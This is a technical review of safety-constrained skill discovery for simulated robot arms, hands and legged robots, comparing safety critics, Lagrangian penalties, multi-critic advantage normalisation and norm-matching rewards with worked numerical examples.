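A box that AMBIDEX shoves at 2 m/s may slide for 33 steps before it leaves the workspace. The safety indicator stays at 0 until then, and by the time it changes to 1, no action can bring the box back. Kim and colleagues therefore developed Safety-Aware Skill Discovery (SASD), which keeps the distance reward of LSD and adds a safety critic that estimates the discounted probability of a violation. SASD lowers the value of actions when this estimate is high, so it penalizes the shove itself.

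SASD addresses a constrained version of the discovery problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\; MI(z;\,s,s')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[I(s)\big]<\varepsilon$$

MI is the mutual information between the skill vector z and a single step from s to s′, and training uses the LSD reward as a proxy for it. The expectation on the right is the share of visited states that are unsafe. The designer sets the limit ε, and a lower ε is stricter.

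### Where the safety critic came from

The idea of learning risk separately from reward is older than skill discovery. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) controlled a simulated feed tank whose level and concentrations had to stay within set ranges. They defined risk as the probability of ever entering an error state, learned it as a second value function, and looked for the best policy whose risk stayed below a chosen threshold. This let them limit the probability of failure directly, which is unknown when the agent only receives a large negative reward for leaving the ranges.

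Kim and colleagues took their critic from *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020), which deals with ordinary tasks. A simulated robot first practises an easier version of a task in which failures are tolerable, such as walking at 0.3 m/s before walking at 0.4 m/s. The critic learns from those failures. When the robot moves on to the harder task, the algorithm samples several actions, discards those with an estimated risk above the limit, and picks among the rest. If none passes, it takes the least risky one. The policy's objective also penalises risky actions.

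The four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster gait, and a version without the critic fell about three times as often. In another test, a simulated five-fingered hand turned a cube in its palm. With the critic, the hand dropped the cube less often than with any competing method, but an unconstrained policy was better at turning it. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the lower turning score to excessive caution.

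They also prove that the risk stays below the limit throughout learning, given four assumptions. The critic must be exact, its training data must cover everything the robot encounters later, and every safe state must have a safe action available. The fourth assumption, an odd one, is that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the limit, which excludes a robot with many small risks.

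SASD uses the same critic but relies on the penalty alone and never discards an action. It passes the skills on to later tasks, but not the critic. The proof depends on discarding risky actions, so it does not apply to SASD. The 2022 workshop version, *Safety-Guaranteed Skill Discovery for Robot Manipulation Tasks*, promised "safety guarantees" in its abstract, while the 2023 title uses the weaker word "aware". Kim and colleagues still write in their conclusion that the method "guarantees high levels of safety" in later tasks, but their evidence is experimental.

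### How the critic estimates risk

The critic's estimate for taking action a in state s, written Q(s,a), follows a recursion:

$$Q(s,a)=I(s)+\big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

If s is unsafe, I(s) is 1 and the second term is 0, so Q is 1. If s is safe, Q is the expected value of Q at the next state and action, multiplied by the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, Q is 0.99 one step before a violation that is certain to happen and about 0.98 two steps before it. If an action has only a 50% chance of causing that violation two steps later, its Q is about 0.49.

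A neural network learns these values from recorded steps. Suppose it gives 0.2 for one safe state, and a delayed copy of it gives 0.6 for the next state. By the recursion, the first value should be 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594, so training reduces the squared difference between 0.2 and 0.594. Training uses the delayed copy because a network trained towards its own latest output can become unstable. Over many updates, the effect of a violation on the values spreads backwards from the step at which the box leaves the workspace to the shove.

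The factor 1 − I(s) ends the recursion at the first violation. Kim and colleagues, like Srinivasan and colleagues before them, also write Q as a discounted sum over all later unsafe states, and the two definitions agree only if the episode ends at the first one. If a box leaves the workspace 50 steps from now and stays out for 100 steps, the sum is about 38, while the recursion gives 0.61. Training uses the recursion, so a correct score never exceeds 1, but a hand that briefly exceeds its speed limit gets the same score as a box that leaves the workspace permanently.

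The network's inputs are the action, the position and velocity of the box, and the state of the robot's joints. They don't include contact forces, so the network must detect a hard press from its other inputs. Its output function is the hyperbolic tangent, which ranges from −1 to 1, so the architecture allows a negative "probability", although training pulls the output towards values between 0 and 1.

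### Violations too far ahead to count

The discount factor determines how far ahead the critic can usefully predict. These are the scores for a violation that is certain to happen:

| Steps until the violation | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.08 | Below 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.006 | Below 0.001 |
| 300 | 0.05 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |

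With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.05, a violation that is certain to happen 300 steps later scores 0.049 and just passes. An uncertain violation can pass when it is fewer steps away. For example, a violation with a 10% chance of happening scores less than 0.05 if it is at least 69 steps away.

A violation's score rises as the violation gets closer, so the penalty does arrive eventually. That is soon enough if the robot can still react, as when a joint drifts slowly towards its stop. It is too late for the sliding box, because the loss can only be prevented 33 steps earlier. The shove scores 0.72 if γ is 0.99, but less than 0.00001 if γ is 0.7, the default of Srinivasan and colleagues. With that default, the critic would treat one of the most typical accidents in skill discovery as harmless. Their tasks and step lengths were different, so 0.7 may have suited them. Kim and colleagues do not state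 which discount they used, so it is hard to judge how far ahead their critic could predict.

Geibel and Wysotzki set γ to 1, which removes the problem and makes their second value function a true probability. But this causes difficulty when a robot runs for a long time. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) points out that the probability of staying safe forever is typically zero in every state, unless the robot can avoid failure with certainty. A perfect critic with γ = 1 and no time limit would then assign every action a risk of 1, giving the policy no basis for treating a gentle push as safer than a hard shove.

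Errors also accumulate more when γ is close to 1. If the network is wrong by 0.001 in the same direction at every step, the total error can reach 0.001/(1 − γ). That is about 0.003 for γ = 0.7, but 0.1 for γ = 0.99, which is twice a limit of 0.05.

The critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) instead estimates the probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps, H, although its training still gives later violations less weight. With H = 300, such a critic would estimate something close to AMBIDEX's episode safety rate.

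### Turning risk into a penalty

SASD combines the two estimates with a Lagrange multiplier λ:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[Q_{\text{skill}}(s,a,z)-\lambda\big(Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)-\varepsilon\big)\Big]$$

Q_skill is the expected discovery reward and Q_safe is the safety critic's estimate. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the robot can either shove the box, with a skill value of 0.8 and a risk of 0.3, or push it gently, with a skill value of 0.5 and a risk of 0.02. The two scores are

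$$0.8-\lambda(0.3-0.05)=0.8-0.25\lambda\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5-\lambda(0.02-0.05)=0.5+0.03\lambda$$

The two scores are equal when λ = 0.3/0.28, or about 1.07. The shove scores higher below that value, even though its risk is six times the limit, and the gentle push scores higher above it.

The limit adds the same amount to both scores, so it cancels out of this comparison and affects behaviour only through the updates to λ. If the average risk is 0.25 and the step size is 0.1, λ rises by 0.02 per round and takes 54 rounds to go from zero past 1.07, and the robot keeps learning to shove until then.

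With a limit of 0.05, λ can rise much faster than it can fall, because the average risk can exceed the limit by up to 0.95 but fall short of it by only 0.05. If λ climbs too high, the policy may therefore stay overcautious for a long time. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, liken the usual update to a controller that reacts only to the accumulated error. This update oscillates and overshoots, which causes violations during training, so they add terms that respond to the current error and its rate of change. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the instability as a broadly recognised problem.

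SASD uses the plain update. Kim and colleagues report that the safety rates settled early in training, so oscillation probably did little harm in their experiments. A temporary rise in violations would matter little in simulation anyway.

### A round of training

Each round has the following steps:

1. Draw three random skill vectors for each simulated scene and run each for 100 steps, which makes an episode of 300 steps.
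2. Record every step, including its safety indicator.
3. Update the skill encoder and use it to calculate the discovery rewards.
4. Update the safety critic with the recursion.
5. Update the policy with the combined objective, then update λ.

Kim and colleagues train the policy with proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that limits how much one update can change the policy. With their settings, changing an action's probability by more than 20% in one update does not improve the training objective further.

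If each of the 16,000 scenes runs one full episode, the critic receives 4.8 million steps per round. Even if only 1% of those states are unsafe, that is 48,000 examples of violations. Kim and colleagues believe this volume of data largely explains why safety improved so quickly. Skill discovery took less than 12 hours in total on a single A100 graphics processor.

The algorithm trains on data from the current policy, which avoids a problem that Srinivasan and colleagues had. Their early critics learned partly from old data in which the robot had acted unsafely. Safe actions looked dangerous in that data because unsafe ones had followed them, so the critics rejected nearly every action. They dealt with this by training the critics on recent episodes.

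Running three skills in a row exposes risks that no skill has alone. One skill might leave the box safely at the edge of the workspace, and the next might push it over the edge. The recursion continues across the switch, so the critic's estimate for the first skill includes part of that risk. Suppose 10% of randomly chosen next skills would push the box out of the workspace 50 steps after the switch. With γ = 0.99, the state at the switch scores 0.1 × 0.61 = 0.061, above a limit of 0.05. The limit therefore favors a first skill that leaves the box further from the edge.

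In Kim and colleagues' formulas, the critic does not take the skill vector z as an input, so it cannot distinguish two skills that take the same action in the same state. One skill may go on to lose the box while the other turns it on the spot. If the first has a true risk of 0.9, the second has none, and both occur equally often, the critic's best estimate is 0.45 for each. It then penalizes the harmless skill as heavily as the harmful one. The box's velocity and the action partly indicate which skill is running, so the error is probably smaller in practice. In later work on a walking robot, Grillotti and colleagues gave their cost critic the skill as an input, so it can assign different risks to two skills in the same state.

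### Safety when skills run in sequence

The safety rate rose as Kim and colleagues lowered the limit ε, which shows that the limit has the intended effect.

After training, changing the number of steps per skill while keeping the episode at 300 steps hardly affected the safety rate. This matters for reuse because a second policy may want to switch skills more or less often than every 100 steps. Extending episodes beyond 300 steps gradually lowered the rate, but it stayed above 90%.

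The fall is expected. Jang and colleagues show that if failure remains possible, the probability of having stayed safe eventually shrinks by a constant factor per step. The "above 90%" figure therefore applies to the lengths that Kim and colleagues tried and would not hold indefinitely.

All these tests used random sequences of skills, which can cause fewer violations than deliberately chosen ones. Suppose z were a direction in a plane, and the box left the workspace only when three skills in a row pushed it in similar directions, with the second and third each within 45° of the first. One in 16 random three-skill sequences would meet this condition, but a second policy trained to move the box to a distant corner would choose such a sequence every time.

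Kim and colleagues also suggest on their project page that a person could steer the robot by choosing skills in sequence, which they call safe teleoperation. The same concern applies, because a person doesn't choose skills at random either. The page gives no safety rate for this use.

### Results on later tasks

The tests with a second policy come closer to deliberate use. Kim and colleagues set three tasks: turning the box to a target orientation, moving it to a target position, and doing both at once. They compared three ways of learning each task:

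| Method | Safety | Speed of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Second policy with SASD skills | High | Fastest |
| Second policy with unconstrained skills | Almost no safe episodes | Second |
| One policy from scratch, with its own safety critic | Lower than with SASD skills | Slowest |

The comparison with learning from scratch is uneven because the skills had already been trained for up to 12 hours. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this when they compare how steadily the methods learned. Pretraining the skills may not be worthwhile for a single task, but the pretraining time per task falls with each further task that uses the same skills.

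The comparison between the two sets of skills is fairer and more surprising, since one might expect a safety limit to slow learning. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that the limit removes many possible movements, so the second policy has fewer to search through, but they didn't test this.

It seems at least as plausible that the second policy benefits because SASD skills keep the box within reach, which gives it more practice moving the box. Kim and colleagues cite Srinivasan and colleagues as having observed the same benefit, but Srinivasan and colleagues' explanation is closer to this one. In their paper, unsafe exploration ended episodes early with little reward, and the critic made learning steadier by preventing it.

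An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding an invisible wall that keeps the box within reach. Unconstrained skills would then no longer waste practice time by losing the box, but the second policy would still have the larger set of movements to search. If SASD skills lost most of their advantage with the wall in place, lost boxes would be the main cause of that advantage.

### What the limit controls

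SASD uses three different measures of safety. The constraint is on the share of unsafe states, the results give the share of safe episodes, and the critic estimates the discounted probability of a first violation. Converting one into another requires assumptions about when violations happen and how long they last.

If a robot has a 0.053% chance of a violation at every step, a perfect critic with γ = 0.99 gives each safe state a score of 0.05. The robot completes only 85% of its 300-step episodes without a violation. If each violation lasts one step, about 0.05% of states are unsafe, while a limit of 0.05 on the share of unsafe states would allow a hundred times as many. If the first violation is instead a lost box that stays lost, about 7.6% of states are unsafe. Each of those states scores 1, which raises the average score to 0.12, so λ would keep rising.

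A designer therefore can't read ε as a failure rate. If violations are brief and the risk is constant, keeping 99% of episodes safe would require an ε of about 0.003. A neural network may not be accurate enough to enforce a limit that small, because errors accumulate when γ is close to 1. The practical solution is to try several values of ε and measure the results, as Kim and colleagues did.

Errors in the critic affect λ too. If the critic underestimates the risk, the average can appear below the limit while violations continue, so λ falls when it should rise. Jang and colleagues argue more generally that constrained learning depends heavily on the quality of the critic, and that badly calibrated critics often make robots overcautious. SASD could easily avoid part of this problem because it already records the safety indicator at every step. It could adjust λ using the measured share of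 unsafe states, the quantity in the original constraint. The critic would then only need to distinguish safer actions from riskier ones.

The published learning curves give little idea of how much the results vary between training runs. Kim and colleagues describe the shaded bands as the standard deviation across random seeds, but add that they took it over the 16,000 parallel episodes, as the variance of the mean, which is a different quantity. If 95% of 16,000 independent episodes are safe, the standard error of that figure is only 0.17 percentage points, however much a second training run might differ. Narrow bands of this kind don't establish their claim that the method is "highly reproducible across different seeds". Kim and colleagues would need to train the skills several times from the start and show each outcome.

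Kim and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation and leave the transfer to a real robot for future work. The critic learned from simulated contact forces, and an impact that stays below 100 N in a simulation with 10 ms steps may exceed that limit on hardware. The critic is used only during training, so the finished skills have no protection against such differences.

### The same method on a Panda arm

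Emukpere and colleagues reran SASD on the Panda arm. They worked from the SASD code, so the rerun is probably faithful to the original. The arm learned to push the cube safely, and SASD had the highest state safety rate of the three existing methods they tested. This is good evidence that the safety critic works on more than one robot.

The skills were much less useful than on AMBIDEX. The arm never learned to grasp or lift the cube, and it moved the cube to clearly fewer parts of the workspace than it did with SLIM, Emukpere and colleagues' method. A second policy could not solve both of their tasks with SASD's skills, but it could with unsafe skills from the version of SLIM without a safety reward. A smaller set of movements therefore doesn't speed up learning if it lacks the ones the task needs.

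Kim and colleagues concluded that, on AMBIDEX, SASD improves safety "without sacrificing much" of the skill discovery, because the discovery reward did not fall noticeably as the limits became stricter. They did not measure coverage, which can be low even when the discovery reward is high, since a skill can earn plenty of that reward by turning a box on the spot.

The safety critic may not be the reason SASD didn't learn to grasp. LSD, which has no safety term, didn't learn to pick up the Panda's cube either. When Emukpere and colleagues combined the LSD reward with a safety penalty using their own method, the skills were very similar to SASD's. Grasping appeared more reliably only after they added a reward for bringing the hand close to the cube, which gave the policy three objectives to balance.

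## Giving each reward and each limit its own critic

SLIM, the method that Emukpere and colleagues developed for the Panda, balances its three objectives by training a separate critic for each reward. Adding the rewards together and training one critic on the total is simpler, but it worked less well.

### Adding the rewards together

Emukpere and colleagues reward the arm for reaching, for discovery and for safety:

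$$r_{\text{reach}}=\frac{1}{\|x_{\text{hand}}-x_{\text{target}}\|^2+\epsilon},\qquad r_{\text{discovery}}=(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z,\qquad r_{\text{safety}}=-I(s)$$

The target is a point the designer chooses, such as the cube's position, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The discovery reward is the one from LSD. The safety reward is −1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise.

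These rewards have very different sizes. Suppose distances are in metres and ε is 0.01. A hand 5 cm from the target earns 80 per step, and moving 2 mm closer adds 1.3, which is more than the arm loses by breaking a limit. Moving the cube 1 cm earns at most 0.01 in discovery reward, so it barely changes the sum. The designer can multiply each reward by a weight, but the right weights change during training, as the arm learns to move the cube further and breaks its limits less often.

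A single critic also has to predict the sum of all rewards and penalties. With γ = 0.99, a hand that stays at the target has an expected return of about 10,000, and staying in unsafe states forever lowers that return by only 100. A 1% error in the critic's estimate can therefore hide a permanent violation.

Even with well-chosen weights, the rewards can conflict. Swinging the arm faster may move the cube further but break the speed limit, so one reward makes the swing more likely and another less likely. Because both rewards train the same network, an update that improves one behaviour can spoil another. *Composite Motion Learning with Task Control* (2023), a paper on simulated characters, adds that a policy trained on a weighted sum may concentrate on the easy objectives, because they keep raising its score. The Panda arm's policy may therefore concentrate on reaching, which is easier than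 lifting.

### Three critics and one policy

SLIM builds on *Multi-Critic Actor Learning*, in which Mysore, Cheng and colleagues (2022) trained agents to act in several distinct styles, using one policy for all the styles but a separate critic for each. Performance improved by up to 56%. Emukpere and colleagues instead assign one critic to each reward, and all three critics are active at once.

Each critic supplies *advantages*. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the critic had estimated. One round of training has these steps:

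1. Run a sequence of randomly drawn skills in each simulated scene.
2. Update the skill encoder.
3. Train each critic to predict the sum of its own reward over the rest of the episode, and calculate the advantages for that reward.
4. Normalise each of the three sets of advantages, by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation.
5. Add the three normalised advantages for each step, with equal weights, and update the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that SASD also uses.

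Unlike SASD's critic, the safety critic receives the skill vector z as an input. It also predicts how many unsafe steps are still to come, whereas SASD's critic estimates the probability of a first violation. Without discounting, a cube that lies on the floor for 200 steps therefore counts 200 times as much as a joint that exceeds its limit for one step.

*SkillX* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot to play football, instead gives each skill its own critic, since the same physical state can have a different expected return under each skill. Those critics share most of their network, while SLIM's are fully separate.

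It isn't obvious that separate critics should change anything. In its simplest form, an advantage is

$$A=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

where V is the critic's estimate for a state. If r is a sum of three rewards and every critic is exact, V is the sum of the three separate estimates, and A is the sum of the three separate advantages. One perfect critic would then give the policy exactly the same update as three. Separate critics can help only because real critics make errors, which are easier to control when each network fits one reward on its own scale, or because the algorithm can normalise the advantages separately. Emukpere and colleagues did not test which matters more. That would require a version with three critics and no normalisation.

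### What normalisation does to rare violations

The effect of normalisation is easiest to see with rewards, so this simplified calculation uses the safety rewards themselves in place of their advantages. If a share p of the states in a batch is unsafe, the average safety reward is −p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The normalised scores are

$$\text{unsafe: }-\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad\text{safe: }+\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

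| Share of unsafe states | Score of an unsafe state | Score of a safe state |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3 | +0.33 |
| 1% | −10 | +0.10 |
| 0.1% | −32 | +0.03 |
| 0.01% | −100 | +0.01 |

The discovery advantages also have a standard deviation of 1 after normalisation, so an unusually good action might score +3. That is enough to offset a violation when 10% of states are unsafe, but not when 1% are.

The penalty for each violation therefore grows as violations become rarer, whereas a Lagrange multiplier falls once the cost is below its limit. This may partly explain why SLIM can match SASD's safety without a limit, although Emukpere and colleagues do not examine it. The combined weight of all the violations in a batch still shrinks as they become rarer, but only by a factor of 30 between the first and last rows of the table, compared with 1,000 for a fixed penalty.

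Real advantages differ in two ways. First, if the critic already predicts a fall when the arm shoves the cube, the shove gets the negative advantage and the fall gets an advantage near zero. Second, when a batch contains no violations, the safety advantages consist only of the critic's errors. Normalisation could enlarge errors of 0.001 to about 1, as large as the discovery advantages, and so add noise to the policy update.

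Normalisation also cancels any change in penalty size. If the designer changes the penalty from −1 to −10, the average and the standard deviation grow tenfold too, and the scores stay the same. To make safety count for more, the designer has to change the weights in the final sum.

*Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (Vijayan, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) trained a walking robot with an arm on given tasks, with almost the same recipe as SLIM. It used one critic each for walking, arm movement and foot contact, and added their normalised advantages without weights. Multiplying all the walking rewards or all the arm rewards by 5 or 10 did not stop the robot from learning both tasks. With a single critic, the robot learned only the task with the enlarged rewards. The comparison confirms that a summed reward is sensitive to scale, but the three-critic version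 is stable largely by design, because normalising each critic's advantages cancels changes in the scale of its rewards.

Sood, Nakhwa and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in *APEX*, where they taught a four-legged robot to imitate animal gaits. Versions with one critic got much worse when the reward for speed was large, while versions with two critics stayed accurate.

Separate critics do not help with a limit that nobody has specified. Vijayan and colleagues' robot sometimes reached the limit of its shoulder joint and triggered its safety mechanisms. Their rewards include no term for joint limits, and they suggest adding a penalty, ending the episode at the limit, or using a constrained version of PPO. They also still add up the rewards within each group, using weights from 0.00001 for joint torque to −400 for early termination.

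### How SLIM performed

In the tests with random skills, SLIM matched SASD's state safety rate and had much higher coverage than DIAYN, LSD or SASD. Emukpere and colleagues plot both results without giving exact values. In the traces of the cube's path, only SLIM consistently picked the cube up and carried it in many directions.

Emukpere and colleagues also trained five reduced versions:

| Version | What the arm learned |
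|---|---|
| Rewards added as they are, one critic | Some grasping and lifting, less varied than with SLIM |
| Rewards normalised and then added, one critic | Less varied movement, and mostly no grasping |
| No reaching reward | Safe pushing with little variety, much like SASD |
| No discovery reward | Safe handling with some lifting, but little variety |
| No safety reward | Varied movement, with an over-extended arm |

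In the second row, normalising the rewards before adding them made grasping rarer, which suggests that different scales were not the whole problem. This may have happened because the reaching reward dominates the raw sum and at least keeps the hand near the cube, an effect that normalisation removes. Emukpere and colleagues attribute the failures to interference between the rewards and leave a closer study of it to future work.

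A second policy could solve both cube tasks, matching a position and matching an orientation, only when it used skills from SLIM or from the version without a safety reward. With either set of skills, it learned much faster than a policy trained from scratch. The safety reward therefore did not stop the arm from learning the skills that these tasks needed.

The position-matching policy was then reused in longer tasks. A planner gave it five points in order, and the arm had to bring the cube within 5 cm of each. Across six such paths, the arm completed 60% to 100% of its attempts, depending on the path. The state safety rate was 99.97% on one path and 100% on the other five. In a test with three cubes, the arm lined them up in every attempt, with a state safety rate of 100%, and stacked them into a small pyramid in 80% of attempts, with a rate of 99.98%.

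These figures are encouraging because the second policy chose the skills deliberately, as it would in real use. The samples are small, though. Emukpere and colleagues do not give the number of attempts, but their averages and standard deviations for the six paths fit ten attempts per path. If so, the five paths without a violation amount to 50 episodes, which is still compatible with a true violation rate of about 6%. The rates also don't account for contact force.

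### What the designer still has to supply

SLIM has no explicit limit on violations. A designer who will tolerate unsafe states 1% of the time cannot set that figure directly and has to train the skills, measure the rate, adjust the weights and train again. SASD does have a limit, ε, and although it is an imperfect control, tightening it made AMBIDEX safer.

The reaching reward also requires someone to decide where the hand should go. That is easy with one cube on a table. In a kitchen with a drawer, a kettle and six cups, a single target would favour skills for one object, and choosing targets for all of them would require some of the task design that skill discovery is meant to avoid. Emukpere and colleagues acknowledge that they assume such a reward is easy to write, and hope to replace it with one the algorithm computes itself.

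### One limit at a time on robot hands

SLIM's safety indicator combines all its limits into a single yes-or-no signal. Research on robot hands gives a better idea of how hard it is to satisfy particular limits, although the hands learn given tasks rather than discover skills. *ReDMan* (Geng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of more than ten tasks for simulated hands, most of which use two five-fingered Shadow Hands.

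Some limits apply to the robot itself. In the "joint" tasks, one joint of the forefinger may turn only 10° either way, half its physical range. The "finger" tasks also limit two other joints, which must stay between 22.5° and 67.5° although they can turn from 0° to 90°. Other limits protect nearby objects. The hands must take two bottles from a tight row of five without touching the rest, or pull one block from a Jenga tower of 16 without moving the others by more than 0.1 mm.

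Geng and colleagues allow for several limits in their general definition but use only one cost per task. They compared eight constrained algorithms on four tasks in which one hand throws an object to the other. The table gives the reward and then the cost for four of them:

| Algorithm | Throw, finger limit (cost ≤ 40) | Throw, joint limit (cost ≤ 30) | Underarm catch, finger limit (cost ≤ 40) | Underarm catch, joint limit (cost ≤ 30) |
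|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4.6 / 32.4 | 6.2 / 29.5 | 21.6 / 34.7 | 2.7 / 29.3 |
| PPO-Lag | 17.4 / 27.7 | 22.4 / 71.2 | 25.5 / 65.6 | 24.1 / 64.4 |
| FOCOPS | 13.9 / 39.7 | 19.8 / 33.5 | 19.0 / 38.6 | 4.1 / 32.5 |
| PCPO | 3.1 / 70.2 | 3.1 / 70.2 | 0.3 / 3.2 | 0.3 / 5.0 |

PPO-Lag, which is PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, earned high rewards on all four tasks but broke the limit on three. On both joint-limit tasks, its cost was more than twice the limit. CPO, which checks each policy update against an estimate of its cost, was the only one of the eight algorithms to meet every limit, but its reward was usually much lower. PCPO first improves the reward and then moves the policy back towards the limit. On the last two tasks it had low costs but earned almost no reward, so the hands were probably achieving very little. Its figures for the first two tasks are identical, which may be a copying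 error.

Across all eight algorithms, only 17 of the 32 results were within the limit, so satisfying even one limit is difficult when a hand has dozens of joints.

A limit can improve performance. On the Jenga and bottle tasks, PPO-Lag earned far more reward than ordinary PPO. Geng and colleagues explain that the hand can pull out the right block more easily if it leaves the others in place.

### Two limits on the same cost

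MDPO limits both the total cost of an episode and the highest cost at any step. Zhou and colleagues tested it on five ReDMan tasks, replacing the benchmark's yes-or-no costs with continuous ones that grow with the severity of a violation. They set the limits to 35 for the total and 1 for a single step. Each limit rules out behavior that the other allows. A hand with a cost of 0.9 at every step never exceeds the single-step limit but passes the total limit after 39 steps, while a single spike of 20 breaks only the single-step limit.

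A critic predicts sums, so it cannot learn a maximum directly. MDPO gets around this by recording the highest cost so far, M, and counting only increases in it:

$$D_t=\max(c_t-M_t,\,0),\qquad M_{t+1}=M_t+D_t,\qquad M_0=0$$

If four steps have costs of 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 1.3, the highest cost so far, M, increases by 0.2, 0.6, 0 and 0.5. These increases add up to 1.3, the highest of the four costs. Further steps at 1.3 add nothing to this sum, but they still count towards the total cost. The policy and the critics also receive M as an input, because the next increase depends on it.

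MDPO has three critics, for the task reward, the total cost and the increases in the highest cost. Unlike SLIM, it doesn't add their advantages in one update. It first improves the policy with PPO on the task reward alone. A separate update then reduces both kinds of cost while keeping the policy close to the improved version:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\omega_C L_C(\pi)+\omega_D L_D(\pi)+\kappa\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{improved}})$$

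L_C and L_D estimate how a change of policy would affect the total cost and the highest cost. The last term measures how much the new policy's actions differ from those of the improved policy, and κ sets its strength. The weights ω_C and ω_D rise when the corresponding cost is above its target and fall when it is below. The target for the total cost is 31.5, which is 90% of the limit, to leave a margin. For the highest cost, Zhou and colleagues use the 95th percentile across episodes, because an average over many harmless episodes could hide a few severe ones. The worst 5% of episodes can still go beyond the limit without raising the weight.

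The second update, which Zhou and colleagues call a projection onto the set of safe policies, is in practice a penalty whose adjustable weights each have a fixed upper bound. It therefore does not guarantee that the policy meets either limit.

The experiments compared MDPO with three other constrained algorithms, adapted to handle both limits, using three random seeds for each. MDPO's success rates were similar or higher, with the clearest advantage in grasping, and its total cost generally stayed below or close to the limit. Some of the other algorithms met the limit on the total but still had many single-step violations. The results appear only as learning curves, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

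Removing either limit worsened the results on the two tasks where Zhou and colleagues tried it. When they limited only the total, single-step violations became more frequent. Violations were rare with only the single-step limit, but the hand learned its task more slowly and less steadily. They also ran the grasping policy on a real arm and hand, which picked up an object, but they report no success or violation rates for that trial.

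MDPO applies both of its limits to one cost, so it does not show how to balance different physical limits, such as force and joint angle. SLIM could in principle have a separate critic for each. Suppose joints exceed their limits in 5% of states and self-collisions occur in 0.05%. With one combined indicator, the simplified calculation above gives every violation a score of about −4. With separate critics, a joint violation still scores about −4, but a self-collision scores −45, because its score no longer depends on how often joint violations occur. But each added critic contributes another advantage to the sum, which leaves discovery with a smaller share of each policy update.

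## Changing which skills are sought

SASD and SLIM both keep a reward for moving things as far as possible and use a penalty to outweigh it. Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Divide, Discover, Deploy* that such efforts, including SASD, often trade safety against diversity and scalability. The alternative is to change the discovery reward so that it favours extremes less. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) still uses the distance reward, following METRA's objective.

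The methods below were all developed for four-legged robots, which can fall over but don't handle a cube that they could lose. The methods' relevance to robot arms is therefore partly inferred.

### Moving only as far as z asks

LSD leaves out the term that penalizes long displacements, which is why every skill goes as far as it can. Atanassov and colleagues put the term back and call the result norm matching. The length of z now matters as well as its direction:

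$$\max_{\pi,\phi}\;-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)-z\big\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)\|\le\|s_T-s_0\|$$

If z has length 10, the best displacement in the encoder's space is also 10, and going too far costs as much as stopping equally short. The reward for a single step is

$$r=\frac{1}{1+\sigma e},\qquad e=\big\|N(\phi(s')-\phi(s))-z\big\|^2$$

where N is the number of steps in the episode and σ is a scaling constant. The reward is 1 when a step covers exactly one Nth of z, and it falls towards 0 as the error grows.

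Atanassov and colleagues drew z uniformly from a disc of radius 50. In a 300-step episode, the longest z sets a target of 0.17 units per step, the most that LSD achieved on the same task. A z of length 10 sets a target of about 0.03. A quarter of the vectors in the disc are less than half the maximum length, so the robot regularly practises moving slowly.

They compared the methods on a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged research robot, by running 1,000 random skills and recording the body's average speed. Almost all the LSD and METRA skills were fast, whatever the length of z. The norm-matching skills were spread much more evenly between 0 and 3 m/s. The robot still had fast skills, since the longest distance it travelled in an episode was the same as with the older methods. Training took about 15,000 steps longer because the robot had to learn how far to go as well as where.

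Slow skills let a robot stop at a target. To send the robot there, Atanassov and colleagues encode the target state and the current state, use the difference as z, and recalculate it at every step. As the robot approaches, z becomes shorter and the robot slows down. With LSD's skills, the robot repeatedly overshot the target. In a similar simulated test with METRA's skills, it overshot several times and then fell over. A real ANYmal with norm-matching skills reached two targets in succession and stopped at each.

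### Gentle pushes and the edge of the table

The step-by-step reward has a consequence that matters more for an arm than for a walking robot. Suppose an episode has 300 steps, z asks the cube to move 0.3 m, the encoder passes the cube's position through unchanged, and σ is 10 (a value chosen for illustration). These are the total rewards without discounting, with LSD using a z of length one in the same direction:

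| What happens to the cube | LSD | Norm matching |
|---|---|---|
| Slides steadily for 0.3 m | 0.30 | 300 |
| Slides steadily for 0.6 m | 0.60 | 158 |
| Moves 0.3 m in the first 10 steps, then lies still | 0.30 | 153 |
| Never moves | 0 | 158 |

LSD gives the hard shove the same reward as the gentle push. Norm matching gives the shove slightly less reward than leaving the cube alone, because the cube moves far too fast for 10 steps and then stays still for 290. Training with norm matching should therefore reduce the arm's incentive to shove, and shoving causes many lost boxes and some excessive forces.

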